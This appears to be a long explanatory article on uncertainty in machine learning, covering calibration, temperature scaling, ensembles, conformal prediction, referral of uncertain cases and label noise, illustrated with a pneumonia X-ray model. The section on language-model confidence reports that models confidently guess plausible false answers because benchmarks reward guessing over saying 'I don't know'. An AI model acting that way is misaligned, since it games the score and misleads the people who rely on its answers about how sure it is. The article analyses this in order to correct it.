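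Expected log loss is also lowest at p = q, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A model that gives a wrong answer with 99% confidence has a Brier score of 0.98 and a log loss of 4.6. At 99.99%, the Brier score is still about 1, while the log loss doubles to 9.2. A few extreme errors can therefore dominate an average log loss.

Ovadia and colleagues explain that the Brier score also equals uncertainty − resolution + reliability. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. Resolution measures how far the model separates patients into groups with different rates of illness. Reliability, despite its name, measures miscalibration, so lower is better. The table applies the formula to three ways of giving the 1,000 patients a probability of pneumonia.

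| Stated probability of pneumonia | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for everyone | 0.090 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 50% if flagged, 1.2% if cleared | 0.090 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.055 |
| 90% if flagged, 10% if cleared | 0.090 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.090 |

The model in the last row assigns 90% confidence to every prediction, and its ECE, as usually computed, is zero. It ranks patients as well as the model in the second row, but the loss from its false probabilities exactly cancels the gain from its ranking.

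### Temperature scaling

Developers train most classifiers with log loss, a proper scoring rule, but Minderer and colleagues note that this guarantees calibrated probabilities only with unlimited data. With a finite training set, a large network eventually classifies almost every training example correctly. Guo and colleagues observe that it can then lower its training loss further just by becoming more confident. Late in training, one of their networks became more accurate but less well calibrated, as its error rate on the test images fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss rose.

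Temperature scaling corrects this after training, with a single number T:

1. Set aside labelled examples that the model did not train on.
2. Run the model on them and record the logits.
3. Divide every logit by T, convert the results to probabilities, and find the T that gives the lowest average log loss.
4. Use the same T for all future cases.

Dividing the logits by a temperature T above 1 makes the model less confident, and a T below 1 makes it more confident. With T = 2, logits of 6 for pneumonia and 4 for healthy become 3 and 2, and the probability of pneumonia falls from 88% to 73%. Dividing by T never changes which label is most probable, so accuracy stays the same.

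A single temperature cannot correct every calibration error. For the two-class model above, which had an ECE of 0.07, the best temperature is about 1.4. It lowers 95% confidence to 89%, which is nearly right, but it lowers 70% only to 65%, and those answers are correct 60% of the time. The ECE falls to about 0.02.

The method can also go wrong when the held-out set is small. If the model gets every held-out case right, log loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, pushing the probability of each predicted class towards 1. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, suggest keeping T at or above 1 as a simple safeguard. They trace the idea to the statistician D. R. Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether probabilities "vary too much".

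Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling popular. They found that the neural networks of the time were badly overconfident, and that deeper and wider ones were worse. A 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, had an ECE of 16.53%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.26%. The method improved calibration in 18 of 19 tests, and in the other the model was already well calibrated. A more flexible method, which recomputes each logit from all the logits, raised the 110-layer network's ECE to 25.49% because it overfitted the held-out images.

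### Deep ensembles

An ensemble uses the random differences between training runs that D'Amour and colleagues treated as a problem. The developer trains several networks of the same design on the same data, each from a different random start. Each network then processes the new image, and the ensemble averages their probabilities. If five networks give an X-ray probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.30, the average is 0.68, a much less confident prediction than any of the first three networks would give alone.

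The networks' predictions tend to agree on familiar images and differ more on strange ones, so their average is less confident on the strange ones. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks but got most of the benefit from five. They also trained single networks with twice as many filters to check whether ensembles do better merely because they are bigger, but the larger networks were no better calibrated on strongly shifted data. The main drawback of ensembles is that five networks take five times as much computing to train and run.

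### Calibration when the data change

A temperature fitted to one hospital's patients may be wrong for another's. Ovadia and colleagues tested the effect of changed data by distorting photographs in 16 ways at five levels of severity, and by randomly replacing some of the data in Criteo, an advertising dataset. The table gives the median ECE on the altered data. The "dropout" method runs one network many times, switching off random parts each time, and averages the answers.

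| Altered data | Plain network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Criteo advertising data | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

Calibration got worse for every method as the shift grew. On photographs, temperature scaling still helped, but ensembles helped more and performed best under the stronger distortions. On the advertising data, temperature scaling made calibration worse. Ensembles did not improve the ECE there either, although they had the best median Brier score.

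Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers and found that the newest, such as vision transformers, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks Guo and colleagues had tested. Their calibration also declined more slowly under distribution shift. For a while, these results suggested that better models might solve the problem of miscalibration. The amount of pretraining data did not explain the improvement. In one family of models, 300 times as much data raised accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration. Minderer and colleagues suspected that the design of the network mattered more.

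In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that a still newer generation of models was underconfident rather than overconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021 respectively, so the newer model's problem was easy to fix on familiar data.

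The newer models' low confidence helped on shifted data. Shift usually lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence, so an underconfident model can become better calibrated as the images get harder. On ImageNetV2, the ECE of the newer models fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Temperature scaling removes this underconfidence. On the two most severe levels of distortion, it raised the ECE of EVA, another of the newer models, by 0.018 and 0.034. The improvement under shift looks to me more like two errors cancelling out than like reliable estimates of uncertainty, and a developer cannot count on the errors cancelling in a new hospital. The pattern was different on four biomedical datasets, where Hekler and colleagues found that older-style convolutional designs were better calibrated than transformers in both generations.

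In the study closest to the pneumonia example, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, including chest X-rays from different scanners and patient populations. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles of the fine-tuned models did best. Calibrating each network before averaging worked better than calibrating the average. For a single model, adding a few unrelated images, such as pictures of textures, to the held-out set helped most. Methods designed specifically for shift did not necessarily beat simpler ones, and improving calibration on shifted data often worsened it on familiar data.

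So a hospital has good reasons to prefer a fine-tuned ensemble, but it still has to check the probabilities on its own patients. Label shift alone can make them miscalibrated, because a temperature fitted when pneumonia was common doesn't correct for pneumonia becoming rare.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The average of an ensemble's predictions doesn't show why the ensemble is uncertain. Suppose two networks both give one X-ray a 50% chance of showing pneumonia. For a second X-ray, one network gives 90% and the other 10%. The average is 50% each time. Both networks rate the first image as ambiguous, but they have learned different things about the second, and more training examples might reduce that disagreement.

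Researchers call uncertainty that comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data *aleatoric*, from the Latin for dice, and uncertainty that comes from what the model has not learned *epistemic*. A common way to separate them uses entropy, H, which for a yes-or-no question is 1 bit at 50% and 0 at certainty. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, give the formula as

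$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_w[p_w]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(p_w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; w)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

in simplified notation, where $p_w$ is the prediction of a network with parameters w and $\mathbb{E}_w$ is the average over networks. The last term, the mutual information, measures how much the networks disagree. Both X-rays have a total of 1 bit. For the first, each network's own entropy is 1 bit, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. For the second, each network's entropy is 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty.

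Researchers disagree about what epistemic uncertainty means. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, ICML 2025) describes a learner who has narrowed the possibilities to two hypotheses, that the answer is always yes or that it is always no. This is like knowing that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. By the formula above, the learner's epistemic uncertainty is 1 bit, the highest possible, because the two hypotheses disagree completely. Other researchers define epistemic uncertainty by how many hypotheses are still plausible. By their definition it is almost zero, because only two remain out of infinitely many.

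The definitions also disagree in the other direction when a learner thinks every bias of the coin from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This learner has maximal epistemic uncertainty by the second definition, but only 0.28 bits by the formula. A third group measures epistemic uncertainty by how far an input is from the training data, which can't be calculated for the coin unless we know what data the learner had seen.

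Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem. It is supposed to be the part that nobody can reduce, but what can be reduced depends on what a developer is allowed to change. If someone fits a straight line to curved data, some error will remain however much data they collect. Some researchers call that error aleatoric, but others say a curved model would remove it. New measurements can also change what counts as aleatoric. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) describes how a second feature can separate two classes that overlapped on the first. At the hospital, a blood test might do this for ambiguous X-rays. The test would lower aleatoric uncertainty but raise epistemic uncertainty, because the same number of patients would be spread over many more combinations of X-ray and blood result.

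Aleatoric and epistemic estimates are also hard to tell apart in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues report a 2024 study led by Bálint Mucsányi that tested methods ranging from deep ensembles to Gaussian processes. The rank correlations between the two estimates were between 0.8 and 0.999, where 1 means they rank the inputs identically. The aleatoric estimates were about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting inputs unlike the training data, which is supposed to be an epistemic task. The epistemic estimates were just as good at predicting where human annotators would disagree. A hospital that used one estimate to flag knee X-rays and the other to flag ambiguous lung X-rays would flag mostly the same images with both.

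Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the problem lies in the concepts and not just the estimates, because even in a simple linear model the two kinds of uncertainty interact and do not add up to the total. They accept that the terms are still useful for explaining what a method is for and for choosing which new examples to label, and ask only that researchers define the terms whenever they use them.

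Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, make a stronger case for keeping the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. They define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that an available experiment could reduce, and measure it by how much entropy the experiment should remove on average. An experiment can be a new training example, a search or a question to the user. For example, if someone asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out, the answer may depend on the country, so the chatbot can ask which country the user means. An earlier paper computed the same reduction in entropy from clarifying a question, but called it aleatoric uncertainty.

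I find this the most useful of the definitions because people can use it to decide what to do. It also means that whether uncertainty is epistemic depends on the circumstances. For example, the uncertainty from an unclear X-ray is epistemic if the hospital can take another image and aleatoric if it can't.

### Confidence in language models

A classifier gives a probability for each of a fixed set of labels, but a language model can write the same answer in many ways, so developers have to construct a confidence score for its answers. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys the methods, most of which use one of three kinds of evidence.

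**Token probabilities.** A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, so long answers get low scores even when the model is confident in each token. Ten tokens at 95% each, for example, give about 60%. Developers often correct for length, but a deeper problem is that the probability of one correct answer is split between different wordings, such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris". The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every company provides.

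**Agreement among samples.** The developer asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and groups answers that mean the same thing. If seven of ten answers are "Paris", the confidence is 70%. This method needs only the text of the answers, but generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. It also gives a wrong answer high confidence when the model makes the same mistake every time.

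**Stated confidence** is a score the developer gets by asking the model how sure it is, or by showing it an answer and asking whether the answer is correct. In the second case, the probability of the word "true" can serve as the score. This takes little compute, but the stated number is generated text, and nothing guarantees that it matches how often the model is right.

Developers can adjust any of these scores with labelled examples, much as they do with temperature scaling, but they first need a way to decide which answers are correct. For free-form text, they may use human judges, another language model or a measure of word overlap, and the choice can change a study's results.

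Training also affects calibration. According to a 2025 study by Nakkiran and others, cited by Mattei and Loureiro, language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, when they have only learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning, both standard in today's models, then tend to harm calibration.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) attributes hallucinations partly to how developers grade models. Kang and colleagues cite it for the finding that uncertain models tend to give plausible false answers when they should say "I don't know". Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can never lower the score. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the rest. If it guesses, it averages a score of 70 with 30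 false answers. If it answers "I don't know" instead, it gives no false answers but ranks lower because it scores only 60.

The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. With a penalty of one point, the guesser's average score falls to 40, while the honest model's stays at 60. In general, if a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. A benchmark with t = 0.75 would deduct three points for each error. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions. This scheme would make abstaining worthwhile, but it rewards only a correct decision about whether to answer. To reward an accurate probability, a benchmark would need a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score.

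Results from 2026 show progress on some of these problems. Rabanser and colleagues found better calibration in the confidence that recent agents stated after finishing a task. This is compatible with Nakkiran's finding about reinforcement learning, which concerns the probabilities with which a model produces its answers.

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared 21 methods on five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families, using trivia, school mathematics and programming problems. They scored the methods on measures including ranking and calibration. Two methods based on agreement among samples did best overall, though the results depended on the task and on whether the model wrote out its reasoning. These models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, on which the methods may compare differently.

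Ou and colleagues also found that larger models had lower uncertainty, which they describe as a scaling law. Lower uncertainty is an improvement only if accuracy rises to match. If an overconfident model became more confident without becoming more accurate, it would still follow this law, but its calibration would get worse.

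## Prediction sets and declining to answer

When a case is uncertain, a developer can have the model return, instead of a single label, a set of labels that probably includes the true one, or have it pass the case to a person. Both options start from a confidence score.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, turns a model's scores into sets of labels with a chosen coverage, or chance of containing the true label. The common version, split conformal prediction, uses labelled cases that the model did not train on. Suppose the hospital extends its pneumonia model to choose among five findings (pneumonia, heart failure, a tumour, a collapsed lung or healthy lungs) and wants sets that miss the true finding at most 10% of the time:

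1. Run the model on 99 held-out X-rays whose true findings are known.
2. Score each X-ray as one minus the probability that the model gave to the true finding, so a high score means a poor prediction.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new X-ray, score all five findings in the same way and return every finding that scores at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set includes every finding with a probability of at least 15%. An X-ray with probabilities of 70% for pneumonia, 20% for heart failure and little for the rest gets the set {pneumonia, heart failure}. An X-ray with 96% for pneumonia gets only {pneumonia}.

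With n held-out cases and an error target α, the threshold is the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. With a 10% target and fewer than nine cases, that rank exceeds the number of scores, so the prediction set must include every label. For a numerical prediction, the score can be the distance between the predicted and true values, which makes the set an interval. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) applies the method to radiotherapy planning.

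### Why the guarantee holds

The method assumes that the held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, explain why this is enough. Add the score of the new patient's true finding, which the hospital does not yet know, to the 99 held-out scores. If all 100 are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Whenever it is, it is also no higher than the 90th smallest of the other 99, and the set includes the true finding. In general,

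$$P\big(Y_{\text{new}} \in C(X_{\text{new}})\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee holds even if the model is poor. If the model's probabilities had nothing to do with the X-ray, each finding would have the same 90% chance of inclusion, and the average set would contain 4.5 of the five findings, too many to be useful. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call the choice of score the most important decision in using the method, because a poor score produces needlessly large sets.

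The 90% is an average over possible held-out samples as well as over future patients. With a particular sample of 99 X-rays, long-run coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, compared with about one point for a sample of 999.

### Coverage for groups and individuals

Overall coverage of 90% can hide large differences between patients. Coverage could be 95% for four fifths of them and 70% for the rest, since 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. Researchers call the overall figure marginal coverage. Conditional coverage means 90% coverage for patients with any given features. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The doctor's ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and for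 none of those under 25.

In the original pneumonia task, which has only two labels, a rule that calls everyone healthy would have 90% marginal coverage while missing every patient with pneumonia. Hullman and colleagues found applied papers that describe conformal sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty, which misreads the guarantee.

A hospital can fix part of the problem by calculating separate thresholds. To decide whether to include "pneumonia", it can compare a new patient's score only with those of held-out patients who had pneumonia, which guarantees 90% coverage for patients with pneumonia. It can do the same for age groups, provided it chooses the groups without looking at the held-out data and each group has enough held-out cases.

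The groups cannot be as small as a single patient. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that any method guaranteeing 90% coverage for every individual input, whatever the data distribution, must return uninformative sets. The proof assumes that each exact input has zero probability of recurring, which is a reasonable approximation for X-rays.

For any X-ray x and finding y, we can construct a second population that differs from the real one only in that one patient in a billion has exactly this X-ray, with y as the true finding. In that population, the method must include y in its set for x at least 90% of the time. But 1,000 labelled cases have at most a one-in-a-million chance of including such a patient, so they look almost exactly like 1,000 cases from the real population. The method must therefore include y about 90% of the time in the real population too, and because we can make the added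 patient as rare as we like, "about 90%" becomes "at least 90%". This applies to every y, however implausible, so the average set must contain at least 4.5 of the five findings, no better than the model whose probabilities had nothing to do with the X-ray. Numerical predictions would need intervals of infinite expected length.

Barber and colleagues considered a weaker goal, 90% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A hospital can achieve this by aiming for 99% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect only a tenth of its members. The sets would be very large, though, and the researchers prove that no method can do substantially better without assumptions. Smaller sets are possible if the guarantee covers only a limited family of groups, such as groups of similar patients. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage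 control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for estimating the average or median outcome of patients with given features.

Although these theorems rule out a guarantee, a method may in practice cover most kinds of patient about equally well. The hospital can check this for any group with enough labelled cases.

### Weighting for a known shift

Patients at a new hospital are usually not exchangeable with those in the held-out sample. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) adapts the method using the ratio $w(x)$ from importance weighting. Each held-out score gets the weight $w(X_i)$, and the new patient adds $w(x)$ to the total. The threshold is the lowest score for which the held-out scores at or below it have at least 90% of the total weight. If the new patient's own weight is more than 10% of the total, the set has to include every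 label.

They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, splitting the data at random 5,000 times. Ordinary conformal intervals averaged 90.2% coverage on familiar data but only 82.2% after an artificial shift. Weighting with the true ratios restored coverage to 90.8%. They also estimated the ratios by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. Using the classifier's odds as weights gave 91.0% coverage.

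Weighting reduces the effective sample size, which is commonly approximated as $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. In the earlier example of a hospital with more older patients, those over 65 had a weight of 3 and younger ones 0.5. A sample of 100 with 20 patients over 65 then has an effective size of 100²/200 = 50, so coverage varies more from sample to sample. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows how to guard against an unlucky sample by aiming for higher coverage than the hospital needs.

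The method makes the same assumptions as importance weighting in training, including an unchanged $P(Y\mid X)$, and it needs accurate ratios. The wing data had only five input variables. With X-rays, the classifier may separate the two hospitals' images almost perfectly. Zech and colleagues trained a network that could almost always identify which hospital an image came from. Held-out images that look nothing like the new hospital's would get weights near zero, leaving almost no usable sample. Weighting by age alone would avoid this, but it would be valid only if nothing else about the patients or images had changed.

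Hullman and colleagues point to online methods for shifts that nobody can describe in advance. These methods adjust the threshold based on whether recent prediction sets contained the true label. A hospital could use them only if it learned the true diagnoses soon enough.

### Deciding when to refer a case

Selective prediction lets a model abstain, usually by passing the case to a person. C. K. Chow published the optimal rule for this in 1970. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a referral costs c. Answering has an expected cost of one minus the probability of the most probable label, so the model should abstain whenever

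$$1 - \max_y P(y\mid x) \ge c$$

With c = 0.2, the model answers only if it is more than 80% sure. With two labels, referral is worthwhile only if c is below 0.5. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets c vary from case to case, as it might when no radiologist is on duty.

The same reasoning works when some errors are worse than others. Suppose a hospital assigns a loss of 1,000 to a missed case of pneumonia, 100 to a false alarm and 50 to a referral. If p is the probability of pneumonia, clearing the patient has an expected loss of 1,000p and flagging the patient has an expected loss of 100(1 − p). To minimize expected loss, the hospital should clear patients whose probability is below 5%, flag those above 50% and refer the rest.

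Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, a condition that *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible to meet in practice. But their exact values matter only near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when c is 0.2, it makes no difference whether the true probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96.

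If the costs are hard to state, a developer can plot the error rate against the share of cases answered. Researchers also call this share coverage, but it is different from the coverage of prediction sets. The model from the calibration example is right on 90% of its 600 more confident answers and 60% of the other 400. Its error rate is 22% if it answers every case and 10% if it answers only the 600, but people then have to handle the other 400.

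### Abstention and gaps between groups

The error rate can be lower overall but higher for some groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied five datasets on which models are known to use spurious features. One consisted of chest X-rays. Models detect fluid around the lungs partly from the tubes used to treat it, so they do worst on patients with fluid but no tube.

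As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets. Accuracy on the worst group fell when the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities. On the X-rays and two other datasets, worst-group accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. It improved steadily only on MultiNLI, a language dataset, and even there the worst group fell further behind the next worst. When the model answered only half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the next worst.

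This happens because a model that relies on a spurious feature is often confident where that feature is misleading, so a higher threshold removes low-confidence correct answers and keeps high-confidence wrong ones. Jones and colleagues analyse this with the margin, which is the model's confidence, counted as positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one. If a group's margins follow a normal distribution with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1, the model is right about 31% of the time on that group. Answering only when its confidence is above 1 lowers its accuracy to 18%. With a mean of +0.5, the same threshold raises accuracy from 69% to 82%.

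Group DRO, a training method that focuses on the worst-performing group, largely solved the problem in the experiments. The resulting models had similar accuracy across groups even without abstaining, and abstaining then helped every group.

Abstention can also affect groups unequally. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups, so these groups' cases are more likely to be decided without the model.

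### Experiments with people

A set of labels or a referral helps only if people then make better decisions. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a pre-registered randomised trial with 450 paid members of the public. Each person did one of three tasks with no help, with the model's three most probable labels, or with a conformal set. The two kinds of set had nearly the same coverage, so the main differences were that conformal sets were smaller on average and varied in size with the model's uncertainty.

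| Task | Average size of conformal set | Gain in accuracy over three-label sets, in standard deviations | Accuracy of model alone | Did people with conformal sets beat the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds | 1.68 | 0.5 | 83.3% | Yes |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 2.49 | 0.4 | 67.2% | No |
| Types of name in Wikipedia sentences | 1.82 | 0.7 | 91.1% | No |

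All three gains were statistically significant, and the gains over no help were larger. In the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three-label sets. Conformal sets did not consistently make people faster. They helped most when they contained a single label. Where the model was poor at recognising certain objects, its sets tended to make people worse at recognising them too.

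The trial is good evidence for conformal sets over fixed-size ones, but it did not compare conformal sets with calibrated probabilities. Hullman and colleagues doubt that sets would do better. The set {pneumonia, heart failure} looks the same whether the probabilities are 70% and 20% or 45% and 45%, and a doctor weighing the costs of treatment would want to know which. Hullman and colleagues cite work showing that sets are the best aid for someone who wants to limit the worst possible outcome, but not every doctor has that aim.

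The evidence on abstention is less encouraging. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 US clinicians written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They handled three cases alone and then six with a model. For about half of the clinicians, chosen at random, the researchers replaced the model's wrong predictions with a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers the decisions on which the model was wrong, plus a few on which it was right but the researchers withheld its prediction for realism.

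| | Correct decisions | Unneeded treatments | Missed treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had to confirm beforehand that they understood it did not mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a clinical decision support tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference.

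The study was an online survey in which everyone first saw the cases without a model, so the figures may not carry over to a hospital ward. They still undermine the way most evaluations of abstention simulate human decisions, which is to assume that people decide referred cases as they would have without a model. If that assumption is wrong, the referral cost in Chow's rule is wrong too. The study also used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so a real system would let more errors through.

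### Sets and abstention for language models

For multiple-choice questions, conformal prediction works for language models much as it does for classifiers. Open-ended questions are harder because nobody can list and score every wording of a correct answer, so developers sample several answers and build the prediction set from those. If the samples include no correct answer for 15% of questions, sets drawn from them can have at most 85% coverage. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) proposes a calibration procedure that accounts for this limit.

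Someone also has to decide which answers count as correct. Some methods accept an answer if another model judges that it follows from the reference answer. The guarantee then applies to that judgement, and *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) warns that incomplete or misleading answers can still pass. Other methods delete doubtful claims from a long answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these methods can be less reliable on some topics than others, and can delete so much that the answer is no longer useful.

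The simplest approach, which Kang and colleagues describe, is to flag any answer whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Conformal abstention adds a guarantee, but methods differ in what they guarantee. Some earlier methods limit the chance that a model both answers and is wrong. A model that answers 10 of 100 questions and gets five wrong meets a 5% limit, although half of its answers are wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention* aims instead to limit the share of errors among the answers the model gives, which is what a reader of those answers would want to know.

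## Noisy and contaminated data

Temperature scaling, conformal thresholds and every test score described so far rely on labelled cases and assume the labels are right. A hospital's labels usually come from reports by radiologists, who sometimes miss things. The problem is harder for makers of very large datasets. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) point out in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* that experts cannot label that many examples by hand, so developers pay non-experts, or search for "cat" and label every picture in the results "cat".

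The harm depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many.

### Kinds of error

| Kind of error | Pneumonia example |
|---|---|
| Random flips | A software fault reverses one label in five, whatever the X-ray shows |
| Flips that depend on the class | Radiologists miss some pneumonia but never report it in healthy patients |
| Flips that depend on the case | Radiologists miss faint pneumonia more often than obvious pneumonia |
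| Honest disagreement | Two careful radiologists read the same X-ray differently |
| Corrupted inputs | The label is right, but the image is damaged |
| Poisoning | Someone adds images chosen to make the model fail |

When radiologists honestly disagree, there may be no correct label to restore. The hospital can instead record the share who saw pneumonia and train the model to predict that share.

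A label transition matrix T describes flips that are random or depend on the class. If y is the true label and ỹ the recorded one, the entry in row i and column j is

$$T_{ij} = P(\tilde y = j \mid y = i)$$

Suppose radiologists record 40% of ill patients as healthy and make no errors the other way. With "healthy" first and "ill" second, the matrix is

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

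If the flips depend on the case, each X-ray needs its own matrix.

The statistician Peter Huber proposed a more general model in 1964. It treats the data as draws from the mixture

$$(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q$$

where P is the distribution of interest, ε is the share of contaminated data, and Q can be any distribution at all. Random flips of 20% of labels fit this model with ε = 0.2 and Q equal to P with every label reversed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker chooses Q.

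### What wrong labels do to a decision threshold

Suppose a model has learned the recorded labels' probabilities exactly, and let p be the true probability that a patient is ill. If 20% of all labels flip at random, the probability that the record reads "ill" is

$$0.8p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$$

This is above 0.5 exactly when p is, so the best threshold stays at 0.5, even though most of the "ill" labels are now wrong. If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, the records list 80 of them and 180 healthy patients as having pneumonia.

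The probabilities do become less accurate. The model gives a patient who is certainly healthy a 20% chance of pneumonia. The hospital in the earlier referral example cleared patients whose probability was below 5%, so with this model it would never clear anyone.

If radiologists record 40% of ill patients as healthy and make no other errors, a patient with probability p of pneumonia is recorded as ill with probability 0.6p. This exceeds 0.5 only when p is above about 83%, so the model classifies a patient with an 80% chance of pneumonia as healthy. It still ranks patients correctly, so the errors don't reduce its AUROC against the true labels. A hospital that knows the miss rate can correct for it by lowering the threshold to 0.3.

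That remedy fails if the errors depend on the case. Suppose half of the ill patients have faint pneumonia, and radiologists miss 70% of those cases and 10% of the others. The overall miss rate is still 40%. But for an X-ray on which any pneumonia would be faint, the model's probability is 0.3 times the true probability. It never exceeds 0.3, so even the lowered threshold flags none of these patients. The model also ranks patients incorrectly. It gives 0.27 to an X-ray of this kind with a true probability of 90%, but 0.36 to one with a true probability of 40% on which any pneumonia would be obvious.

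These calculations assume unlimited data and a model flexible enough to learn any pattern. Patrini and colleagues cite a theoretical result that even mild random noise can make a simple linear model perform about as poorly as guessing. A large neural network is flexible enough, but with limited data it can also learn the errors.

### Memorisation

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how easily a network can fit random labels. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with a random one. An image classifier with about 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but it scored 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing would give. The same network trained on the true labels also reached 100% on the training images and scored 85.75% on the test images.

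On ImageNet, which has over a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. The researchers had not changed any settings, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with real labels. Networks could also fit random labels when the images were pure noise. Standard techniques for limiting overfitting often failed to stop networks from fitting random labels, although one older network, AlexNet, did not fit them when the researchers penalised large weights.

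Zhang and colleagues also varied the label noise from none to complete. The networks always fitted the training labels perfectly, but test error rose steadily with the noise. This means the networks learned whatever real pattern remained and memorised the rest. A hospital therefore cannot treat a model's perfect fit to its training labels as evidence that those labels are right.

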